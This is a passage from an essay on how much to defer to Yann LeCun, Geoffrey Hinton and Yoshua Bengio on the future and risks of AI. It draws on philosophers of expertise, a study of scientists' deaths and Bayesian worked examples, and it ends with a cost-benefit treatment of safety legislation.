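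LeCun's accusations are hard to reconcile. In October 2026 he called Amodei "deluded", which implies that Amodei believes his own warnings. He also called Amodei and Altman's talk of AI killing everyone "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If so, the warnings go against the two men's own interests. In November, however, he accused Amodei of "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal", leaving Amodei in control. Anthropic denies ever seeking a ban (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*).

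These charges are compatible, because a warning can hurt the industry as a whole while helping one company within it, and people often come to believe what suits them. But the cynical explanation doesn't fit many of the staff. Forlini cites a *Financial Times* report that some employees of AI companies and of Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. People only pretending to be afraid probably wouldn't do that.

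Proving that someone has a motive for making an argument wouldn't show that the argument is wrong. LeCun's November post responded to a video of Amodei telling the US Congress in 2023 that once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor how people use the model or take it back. That would be true even if Amodei had said it purely to hurt competitors. Likewise, LeCun's fear that a few companies will control AI isn't unfounded just because open models suited Meta.

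A researcher's motives matter when listeners have to take a claim on trust. Anyone can check LeCun's formula for compounding errors, so his shares in AMI are irrelevant to it. They would matter a lot if he said that AMI's unpublished experiments were going well.

### One funeral at a time

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. People usually shorten this to "science advances one funeral at a time", and they might apply it to LeCun, who is 66 and dismisses the dominant technology in his field. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke similarly said that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. His rule is folklore, based on some good anecdotes but no systematic count.

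Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) ran a much better test of Planck's idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, which studied what happened to research fields after a leading scientist died. They identified 452 scientists, from a group of nearly 13,000 elite life scientists, who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. Their median age at death was 61. The researchers then used software that groups papers by topic to find the 3,076 small fields these scientists had worked in.

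Fields grow and shrink for many reasons, so the three economists also needed a comparison. They matched these fields with 31,142 others whose stars were still alive. The matched stars were of similar age and had published papers in the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations. The effect of a death is then

effect = (change in fields that lost their star) − (change in matched fields that did not)

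For example, if papers fell by 10% in the first group and 18% in the second, the effect would be about +8 percentage points, even though output fell in both groups. The economists also adjusted for the calendar year and the age of each field. They left out the star's own papers, so the totals couldn't fall just because the star had stopped writing.

| Papers in the field | Change after the star's death |
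|---|---|
| By the star's former collaborators | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, among the most cited 1% of papers | +38% |
| By everyone else, among the least cited quarter | −3%, within the margin of error |
| Total | +5.2%, within the margin of error |

The newcomers were mostly established scientists from other fields, not young researchers or the star's old rivals. They worked on the main questions in the field but drew on more recent ideas and cited less of its existing literature.

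The stars don't seem to have kept outsiders out deliberately. Only three of the 452 had sat on a government grant panel in their last five years, and only another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure in the field. In line with this, papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% after the death of a star with above-median citations, but by only about 4% after the death of one with fewer.

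This is good evidence that eminent scientists affect what others work on, but not that their judgement gets worse with age. Azoulay and colleagues didn't measure whether the stars' opinions were right, and the newcomers' papers didn't generally overturn earlier findings. Most of the effect came from scientists who died relatively young. It was small and uncertain for older stars, though one would expect it to be larger for them if the problem were old people clinging to outdated ideas. The economists also note that earlier studies found little support for the claim that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories.

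"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" warns against applying its results outside the life sciences, especially to fields that need expensive equipment, which now include much of AI. In any case, LeCun didn't hold language models back. They became the dominant approach in the field, including at Meta, where he worked, while he was arguing against them.

Age doesn't explain who is worried either. LeCun is only four years older than Bengio, who disagrees with him. Hinton, the oldest of the three, is in his late seventies and changed his mind at 75.

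### How close are they to the strongest models?

SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026) describes LeCun as having overseen development of Meta's Llama language models. LeCun says he played almost no part in it. His account benefits him, because Llama 4 was a flop, but it also fits the dates better, since he stopped running the laboratory years before the first Llama came out.

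If he is right, he has little first-hand experience of building large language models, although he worked for more than a decade at a company that built them.

Hinton and Bengio aren't much closer to current work. Hinton could see Google's models before the public did, and one that explained why jokes were funny helped change his mind. But he didn't lead their development, and he left the company in 2023. Bengio's group did some of the most important early work on language models, including a 2014 method called attention that transformers later built on. But he has spent his career mainly in universities, and LawZero is working on a different kind of system.

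How much distance from current work matters depends on the question. Anyone can give a public model a hard problem and see how it does, so LeCun didn't need inside access to discover that text-only models could answer his question about the object on the table. Outsiders know much less about why a model improved, what failed along the way, or what a company's next model can do. The people who know these things are rarely independent, because they usually own shares in the company or rely on it for their salary. They also work with colleagues whose careers depend on the same technology.

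Secrecy makes this worse. In 1989 LeCun's group published enough detail for a stranger to rebuild their network 33 years later. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it didn't disclose the model's size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. Other companies now disclose similarly little, so critics like LeCun have to guess how these companies' systems work.

LeCun's own area of research has the same problem. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article from September, gives AMI Labs as an example. LeCun still publishes with university colleagues, and other researchers have reproduced and improved LeWorldModel. But outsiders can't assume that AMI's private results are equally good, because a company can announce only its successes. Meta let anyone download and test V-JEPA 2. If AMI did the same with its best model,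 people could rely less on LeCun's word for how well his approach is working.

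## When should you defer to an expert, and by how much?

LeCun's opinion should count for a lot on how to train a vision network, a little on whether language models will stall, and almost nothing on whether AI could end humanity. The weight of each opinion depends on how much more likely he would be to say it if it were true than if it were false. Philosophers have worked out most of this reasoning, though they usually had doctors, witnesses or priests in mind.

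### Why nobody can check everything

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that people who refuse to rely on experts end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, because no one has the time and training to check everything. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer, for example, without having the evidence himself.

Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors couldn't have explained how the team arrived at a given number.

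Hardwig concluded that a layperson has good reason to believe something if she has good reasons to think an expert has good reasons to believe it. This principle works well for LeCun's early research. Someone who has never trained a network can reasonably believe that sharing weights helps it read digits, because LeCun's group tested this and others repeated the work.

Deferring to experts doesn't help with the dangers of AI, because experts disagree about them. Hardwig accepted that in such cases a layperson has no method for deciding between the experts. She can suspend judgement or pick a side on what he called an "admittedly nonrational basis".

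### Choosing between experts

Another philosopher, Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, was a little more hopeful. He listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between two experts who disagree:

| Evidence | What it suggests about LeCun |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Anyone can check his formula for compounding errors, but few can check what he says about years of video experiments |
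| Agreement from other experts | Hinton and Bengio reject his view of the danger |
| Other experts' appraisals, including credentials | Excellent, but so are Hinton's and Bengio's |
| Interests and biases | His company benefits if people think language models are a dead end |
| Track record | Good on methods, poor on what language models would never do |

Goldman thought track records might be the best of the five, because a claim that only experts can judge today may be one that anyone can judge later. Few people in 2000 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. Similarly, LeCun's claim about the object on the table took some expertise to assess in January 2022, but a year later anyone could type the question into a chatbot. His claim that AI won't destroy humanity is different, because if he is wrong, nobody will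 be able to use the result to choose better experts.

Laypeople can also learn something from an argument they can't fully follow. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Bengio does somewhat better than LeCun by this test, since he has published a long reply to the arguments against him, while LeCun has made much of his case in slides, interviews and posts. But Goldman warned that a quick, smooth answer may only show skill at debating.

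A 2024 reply to Goldman, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, casts doubt on whether such methods reliably lead laypeople to better judgements. That seems too pessimistic about language models, because people can check LeCun's record on them. It is about right for extinction risk from AI, where nobody has a relevant record and both sides have excellent credentials.

### Should an expert's word replace one's own reasons?

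A layperson who has found a real expert could adopt the expert's belief outright, or weigh it along with whatever else she knows.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends the first approach in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014). If you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing an authority than by working it out yourself, then, in her words, the authority's belief "replaces my other reasons". You still have those other reasons, but you no longer weigh them.

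Her main argument comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. To illustrate it, suppose an expert gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, a layperson gets 60, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 42 questions, and the expert will be right on 36 of those. A layperson who always follows the expert will score 90, while one who goes with their own answer in a third of the disagreements will score about 80.

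In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Jennifer Lackey (2018) replies that there are better policies than always following the expert. If the layperson knows for certain that the expert is wrong on three of the questions, and overrules him only on those, she scores 93. But she can recognise those three mistakes only if she keeps weighing her own evidence. Lackey also points out that Zagzebski's approach leaves it unclear what to do when two authorities contradict each other, because the layperson would have to weigh one against the other. Zagzebski accepts that when authorities compete, it is important to distinguish degrees of authority, which seems to allow such weighing after all.

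Lackey would rather treat experts as advisers. Jurors, for example, hear experts from both sides and reach their own verdict, without being told to believe the expert with the better title. LeCun's case supports Lackey's view. Someone who had let his word replace her own evidence in 2022 would have kept believing that a machine can't learn about objects on tables from text, even after seeing a chatbot give the right answer.

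Lackey's own test for good advisers has a weakness, however. She says that laypeople who can't tell which expert is more reliable can still tell who explains things clearly, listens well and keeps an open mind. Those qualities make a good teacher, but they are only loosely related to being right. LeCun explains his ideas unusually clearly and is often rude about people who disagree with him, and neither trait is much evidence of whether language models will stall.

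The philosopher Adam Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives a more exact rule: someone who defers completely to an adviser should believe what she expects he would believe if he also had her extra evidence. This matters for old opinions. A reader in December 2026 who trusts LeCun's judgement should ask what he would say after seeing the proofs of 2026, rather than simply adopt his view of March 2024 that language models are bad at mathematics. He has since changed his mind.

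### What is LeCun an expert on?

Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace, then told the public that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Researchers tested both claims and found them false. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), Nathan Ballantyne uses Pauling as an example of an expert who passes judgement in a field where he lacks competence. Ballantyne says competence requires both enough relevant evidence and the skill to interpret it.

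Some questions belong to several fields. Ballantyne gives the example of what caused the extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs, which requires palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography to answer. The question of whether AI could end humanity is at least as mixed, because it depends on how machines learn, computer security, biology, competition between companies and relations between governments. LeCun and Hinton are experts on only the first of these.

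Ballantyne thinks experts can enter other fields, either by investigating a question without holding a confident opinion on it or by learning what they are missing. When neuroscientists announced that free will was an illusion, the philosopher Al Mele studied enough of their science to assess the claim. Bengio has done something similar since 2023 by turning his research towards safety and chairing the International AI Safety Report. That gives him a somewhat better claim than LeCun or Hinton to know the relevant evidence.

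Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that straying into other fields is defensible more often than most philosophers think, but that experts must also know how and to whom to defer. LeCun shows little such deference to safety researchers, whom he accuses of having an agenda. He could answer with an objection from Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting*, which asks who decides where a field's boundaries are. AI safety is young, and studying a danger for years doesn't prove that someone understands it. But if nobody has mastered the subject, LeCun also has reason to be less confident.

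Expertise also comes in different kinds. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish people who can contribute to a field from people who can discuss it competently with contributors. They later called the second group's expertise "interactional expertise". Collins told Physics World that science would be impossible without it, because nobody in a large collaboration has every skill the project needs. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on their later book, also lists weaker kinds of knowledge. The first is "beer-mat knowledge", such as knowing how a bishop moves without being able to play chess. The next is the popular understanding people get from books and articles, which is suitable only for settled science.

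LeCun is plainly a contributor on vision networks and world models. On the largest language models he seems closer to an interactional expert, because he worked for years at a company that built them but says he had almost no part in it. *Expertise revisited II*, a later paper from Collins's group, divides the expertise that transfers between fields into technical skill and the ability to judge other people's claims. LeCun's technical skill clearly transfers to language models, since they also learn by backpropagation, but his sense of which research programmes will succeed may not, because he developed it on images.

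Most of LeCun's readers have only a popular understanding of AI, and the future of language models is far from settled, so they should be wary of feeling they understand the argument well enough to judge who is right.

These categories are less useful for the extinction question. According to a review in American Scientist, Collins and Evans's scheme makes sense when one specialty is clearly relevant, but not when many specialties compete over a problem.

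### How much should one opinion count?

Probability theory can turn these judgements into numbers. Odds are another way of writing a probability, so that 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and 75% is odds of 3 to 1. When an expert says that something is true, Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(he says it if true) / P(he says it if false)

The prior odds are what the listener thought before hearing him. The fraction measures how strongly his statement depends on the truth. If the listener starts at 50%, the results are:

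| Chance he says it if it is true | Chance he says it if it is false | Ratio | Listener's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 50% |

The expert is equally likely to speak up for the truth in every row. Only the second column changes, and it determines whether the listener becomes nearly certain or learns nothing. In the third row, he would almost certainly say the same thing either way, so his statement barely changes the listener's belief, even if he is a genius and completely sincere.

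Reversals are much stronger evidence. If the claim in the third row is that language models will stall, the expert would deny it 10% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. A denial would therefore double the odds that they won't stall, raising the listener's confidence that they won't from 50% to 67%. So it is weak evidence when LeCun repeats that language models are a dead end, but it would be fairly strong evidence if he said he had been wrong.

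Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which reports paid for by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those paid for by drug companies. Some of the gap may exist because companies choose to study more promising drugs. But a reader who knows these figures should pay special attention when a company's report on its own drug is unfavourable.

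### Two laureates against one

Suppose the question is whether AI is dangerous enough to justify strong precautions. Hinton and Bengio say yes, and LeCun says no. If each of them independently gets such questions right with probability r, the ratio for the whole split is

r × r × (1 − r) / [(1 − r) × (1 − r) × r] = r / (1 − r)

One of the two yes votes cancels the no vote, which leaves the equivalent of a single expert saying yes. From even odds:

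| Experts' verdict | If each is right 70% of the time | If each is right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All three say yes | 93% | 65% |
| Two say yes, one says no | 70% | 55% |

When nobody has had any feedback on a question, experts are probably right closer to 55% of the time than 70%, so the split among them should hardly affect what anyone believes. The effect also depends on the probability a person starts with. Someone who started at 5% would go up to 11% if the experts were right 70% of the time, but only to 6% if they were right 55% of the time.

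All this assumes that the three make their mistakes independently. Goldman shows what happens when they don't. If X and Y both support a claim H, the ratio for the pair is

[P(X says H if true) / P(X says H if false)] × [P(Y agrees with X if true) / P(Y agrees with X if false)]

A guru's devoted follower agrees with him whether he is right or wrong, so the second fraction is 1 and the agreement of even a thousand such followers adds no evidence. The same is true of someone who agrees with the guru only 40% of the time, if that percentage doesn't depend on whether the guru is right. Y's agreement is extra evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong, for instance because Y ran a separate experiment or looked hard for flaws in X's reasons.

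Bengio thinks for himself, but he and Hinton changed their minds within months of each other, after seeing the same new systems. Suppose that, once Hinton has warned of danger, Bengio would join him 80% of the time if the danger is real and 60% of the time if it isn't. Bengio's agreement then multiplies the odds of danger by 1.33, while agreement from an independent expert who is right 70% of the time would multiply them by 2.33. LeCun's dissent cancels Hinton's warning, so a listener who started at 50% ends up 57% confident that the danger is real, instead of 70%.

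If the training that all three laureates share had decided their answers, they would have agreed. It therefore can't explain the split, and it is no reason to discount the majority further. A two-to-one majority is weakened only by influences that affect the two and not the third. Shared training would matter much more if all three agreed, because they might then have inherited the same mistake.

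Colleagues at one company are a clearer example of such influences. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Jacob Coxon's warning and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Hubinger's support is stronger evidence that people at Anthropic hold this view than that the view is correct, since the two had probably heard many of the same arguments at work.

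### Counting the same evidence twice

Someone who has read LeCun's arguments should be careful about giving his views extra weight because of his authority. Hardwig noted that the case for a claim doesn't get stronger when a layperson learns that an expert has evidence for it. The evidence already existed, and the expert's opinion is a sign of it.

Suppose a reader studies LeCun's argument about compounding errors and decides that it doubles the odds that language models will stall, which raises her estimate from 50% to 67%. Then she remembers that he won a Turing Award, treats him as an expert who is right 70% of the time, and multiplies the odds by another 2.33, which brings her to 82%. But if his opinion rests entirely on the argument she has already read, she has counted it twice and should have stayed at 67%.

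She can also make the same mistake in reverse. If she finds a serious flaw in the argument, for example that it doesn't account for errors the model later corrects, she can't still count LeCun's belief as evidence for the conclusion unless she thinks he has other reasons for it.

LeCun may well have evidence that his arguments leave out, from his years of experiments on video prediction. His authority can also reassure a reader who isn't sure she has followed the mathematics. So his standing should still count for something after she has heard his arguments, but for less than it did before.

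### The debate over the laureates

*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, discusses how much weight to give the views of LeCun, Hinton and Bengio on the risks of AI. Its author had a friend who dismissed those risks until Hinton spoke out that May.

The post credits the three as deep learning experts who backed the right method when few others did, but it also gives reasons for caution. They were no longer building the most advanced models, and like nearly everyone else they had not foreseen how fast AI would improve. They had also chosen neural networks because they resemble the brain, which the author thinks is probably not why the networks work. A reader replied that the pioneers copied the brain because it is so capable, and they did find capable networks. That is a fair answer, because someone can choose a good method without knowing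 exactly why it will work.

The author concludes that there are "no real experts" in forecasting AI, at least none comparable to the physicists who predicted what an atomic bomb could do. On this view, the three pioneers should count for more than most other sources, but any one person should count for less than on most subjects, and the friend had changed their mind too much. This advice is sensible for Hinton but less useful for the three as a group, because they disagree, so giving them all more weight mostly cancels out.

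*But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a companion page to a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, argues that the experts' disagreement is evidence of an immature field, because specialists in a mature field don't split two to one over whether their machines could kill everybody. Immaturity is normally reassuring, since physicists who still disagreed about the nature of matter were nowhere near building a nuclear weapon. But AI companies, it says, can make more powerful systems without understanding how they work. The page compares this to physicists setting off larger and larger explosions while still arguing about the basic principles.

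The argument is right that expert disagreement is no reason to relax, and the page includes the caveat that disagreement doesn't prove the book's thesis. But by Bayes' rule, disagreement is evidence of danger only if it is more likely when AI is dangerous than when it isn't, and experts would probably disagree about an unfinished technology in either case. An immature field also gives less support to confident predictions of disaster, including the book's.

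The page's contrast with the Manhattan Project is also somewhat unfair. It says that practically all of the project's scientists would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war could be catastrophic, but physicists could calculate the effects of those weapons. A closer comparison is 1933, when Rutherford and Szilard disagreed about whether anyone could ever release atomic energy on a useful scale.

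Hinton defers to others when he gives his own estimate of AI risk. In 2024 he said that he thought the existential risk was "more than 50%", but that he gives a figure of 10 to 20% to take account of other people's opinions. *Experts are highly concerned*, an article from AISafety.info, also describes this. Newspapers usually quote the lower figure.

Hinton's adjustment is large. If we take his own estimate as exactly 50%, his public estimate as 15%, and his colleagues' estimate as 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, then he gives his colleagues more than three quarters of the weight. That is humble for a Nobel laureate, but Elga's view that people should give an equally good judge's conclusions the same weight as their own could justify it, since Hinton has many colleagues.

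When experts adjust their public estimates to account for each other's views, anyone who combines those estimates can count the same opinion twice. Someone who averages Hinton's public 15% with LeCun's near-zero estimate gets about 7.5%. If Hinton's figure already takes LeCun's opinion into account, that average counts LeCun twice, and averaging their private views would have given about 25%. If every expert adjusted like this, they would seem to agree much more than they do. A reader who follows only one expert should want the adjusted figure, but one who plans to combine several should want their unadjusted figures.

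Hinton's numbers are imprecise. According to TechSpot, he called his 10 to 20% chance of AI taking over "just a wild guess". Elsewhere he has given the same range for human extinction within 30 years, although careful estimates would probably differ between the two events.

### Three things LeCun might say

First, suppose LeCun says that a certain vision network will collapse unless its training includes a penalty to prevent it. He has worked on this problem for decades and would quickly have learned from experiments if he were wrong. He might say it 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, so a listener who thought the claim 50% likely should now think it 90% likely. Zagzebski's advice is nearly the same as Lackey's here, and a layperson should simply believe him. Another specialist should still run the test, since even LeCun's group understated how much LeWorldModel's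 dropout rate mattered.

LeCun's claim that language models will stall is much less informative. He has made it for years, while the models improved greatly, and his company now depends on it. If he would make the claim 90% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it is false, hearing it should raise a listener's confidence in it from 50% to 53%.

Someone could reasonably argue for a figure lower than 80%, because LeCun has changed his mind about programming and mathematics. If the figure were 50%, a listener who started at 50% would reach 64%. But few people should start there, since they can take the public progress of language models into account before they ask LeCun. Someone who starts at 20% after considering that evidence would move only to 22% using the 80% figure, or to 31% using the 50% figure. LeCun's more specific remarks deserve more attention than his verdict. For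 example, when he says that predicting pixels wastes effort, he is reporting on experiments he knows well.

Finally, LeCun says that AI won't end humanity. He said this in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and he still says it after the incidents of 2026. He has had no experimental feedback on this claim, it covers several fields he hasn't worked in, and two people with equal credentials disagree with him. If he would make the claim 95% of the time when it was true and 90% of the time when it was false, a listener who thought it 50% likely should move to about 51% after hearing him.

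Most of this also applies to Hinton and Bengio. Their warnings were more informative at first, because few people expected researchers who had spent their careers advancing the technology to warn about it. Everyone now expects these warnings, so each repetition adds very little. Anyone trying to judge the danger will learn more from the arguments and from tests of real systems than from knowing which side each laureate is on.

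An expert deserves the most deference when they have had prompt feedback, have done the work themselves, and would have said something else if the facts were different. They deserve less as the listener learns their reasons, and less still when equally qualified people disagree.

### Acting without knowing who is right

Hardwig's advice to suspend judgement when experts disagree works for beliefs, but a legislator has to vote, and doing nothing is also a decision with consequences. Collins and Evans point out that politicians usually have to decide before scientists reach a consensus.

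In an invented example, a safety law costs 1 unit and would halve the chance of a disaster that costs 100. If p is the probability of the disaster without the law, passing it makes sense when

p × ½ × 100 > 1

which means when p is above 2%. Legislators who put the risk at 5% and 40% disagree enormously, but they should vote the same way. They would need to settle their disagreement only for a much more expensive law.

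Suppose a legislator is 80% sure that LeCun is right and the risk is negligible, and gives the other 20% to Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. Her overall estimate is 0.2 × 10%, or just over 2%, so she should narrowly support the law even though she thinks LeCun is probably right. People buy fire insurance for the same reason, even though they don't expect their house to burn down.

The same calculation should include LeCun's fear that safety rules would leave a few companies in control of AI. If the law has a 1% chance of causing harm worth 50 units, its expected cost rises from 1 to 1.5 and the threshold for supporting it rises from 2% to 3%, so the same legislator should vote against it.

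This kind of reasoning can go wrong when the imagined disaster is large enough. If the loss were a million units instead of 100, even a tiny weight on one alarming expert would justify almost any law, and anyone could win an argument by describing a worse disaster. Legislators therefore need reasons for the weight they give each expert, and they need to count the possible disasters on both sides. Starting with measures that impose little burden and are easy to reverse also helps. For example, a rule that makes developers report serious accidents would burden them little if LeCun is right, and the reports would help show whether he is.
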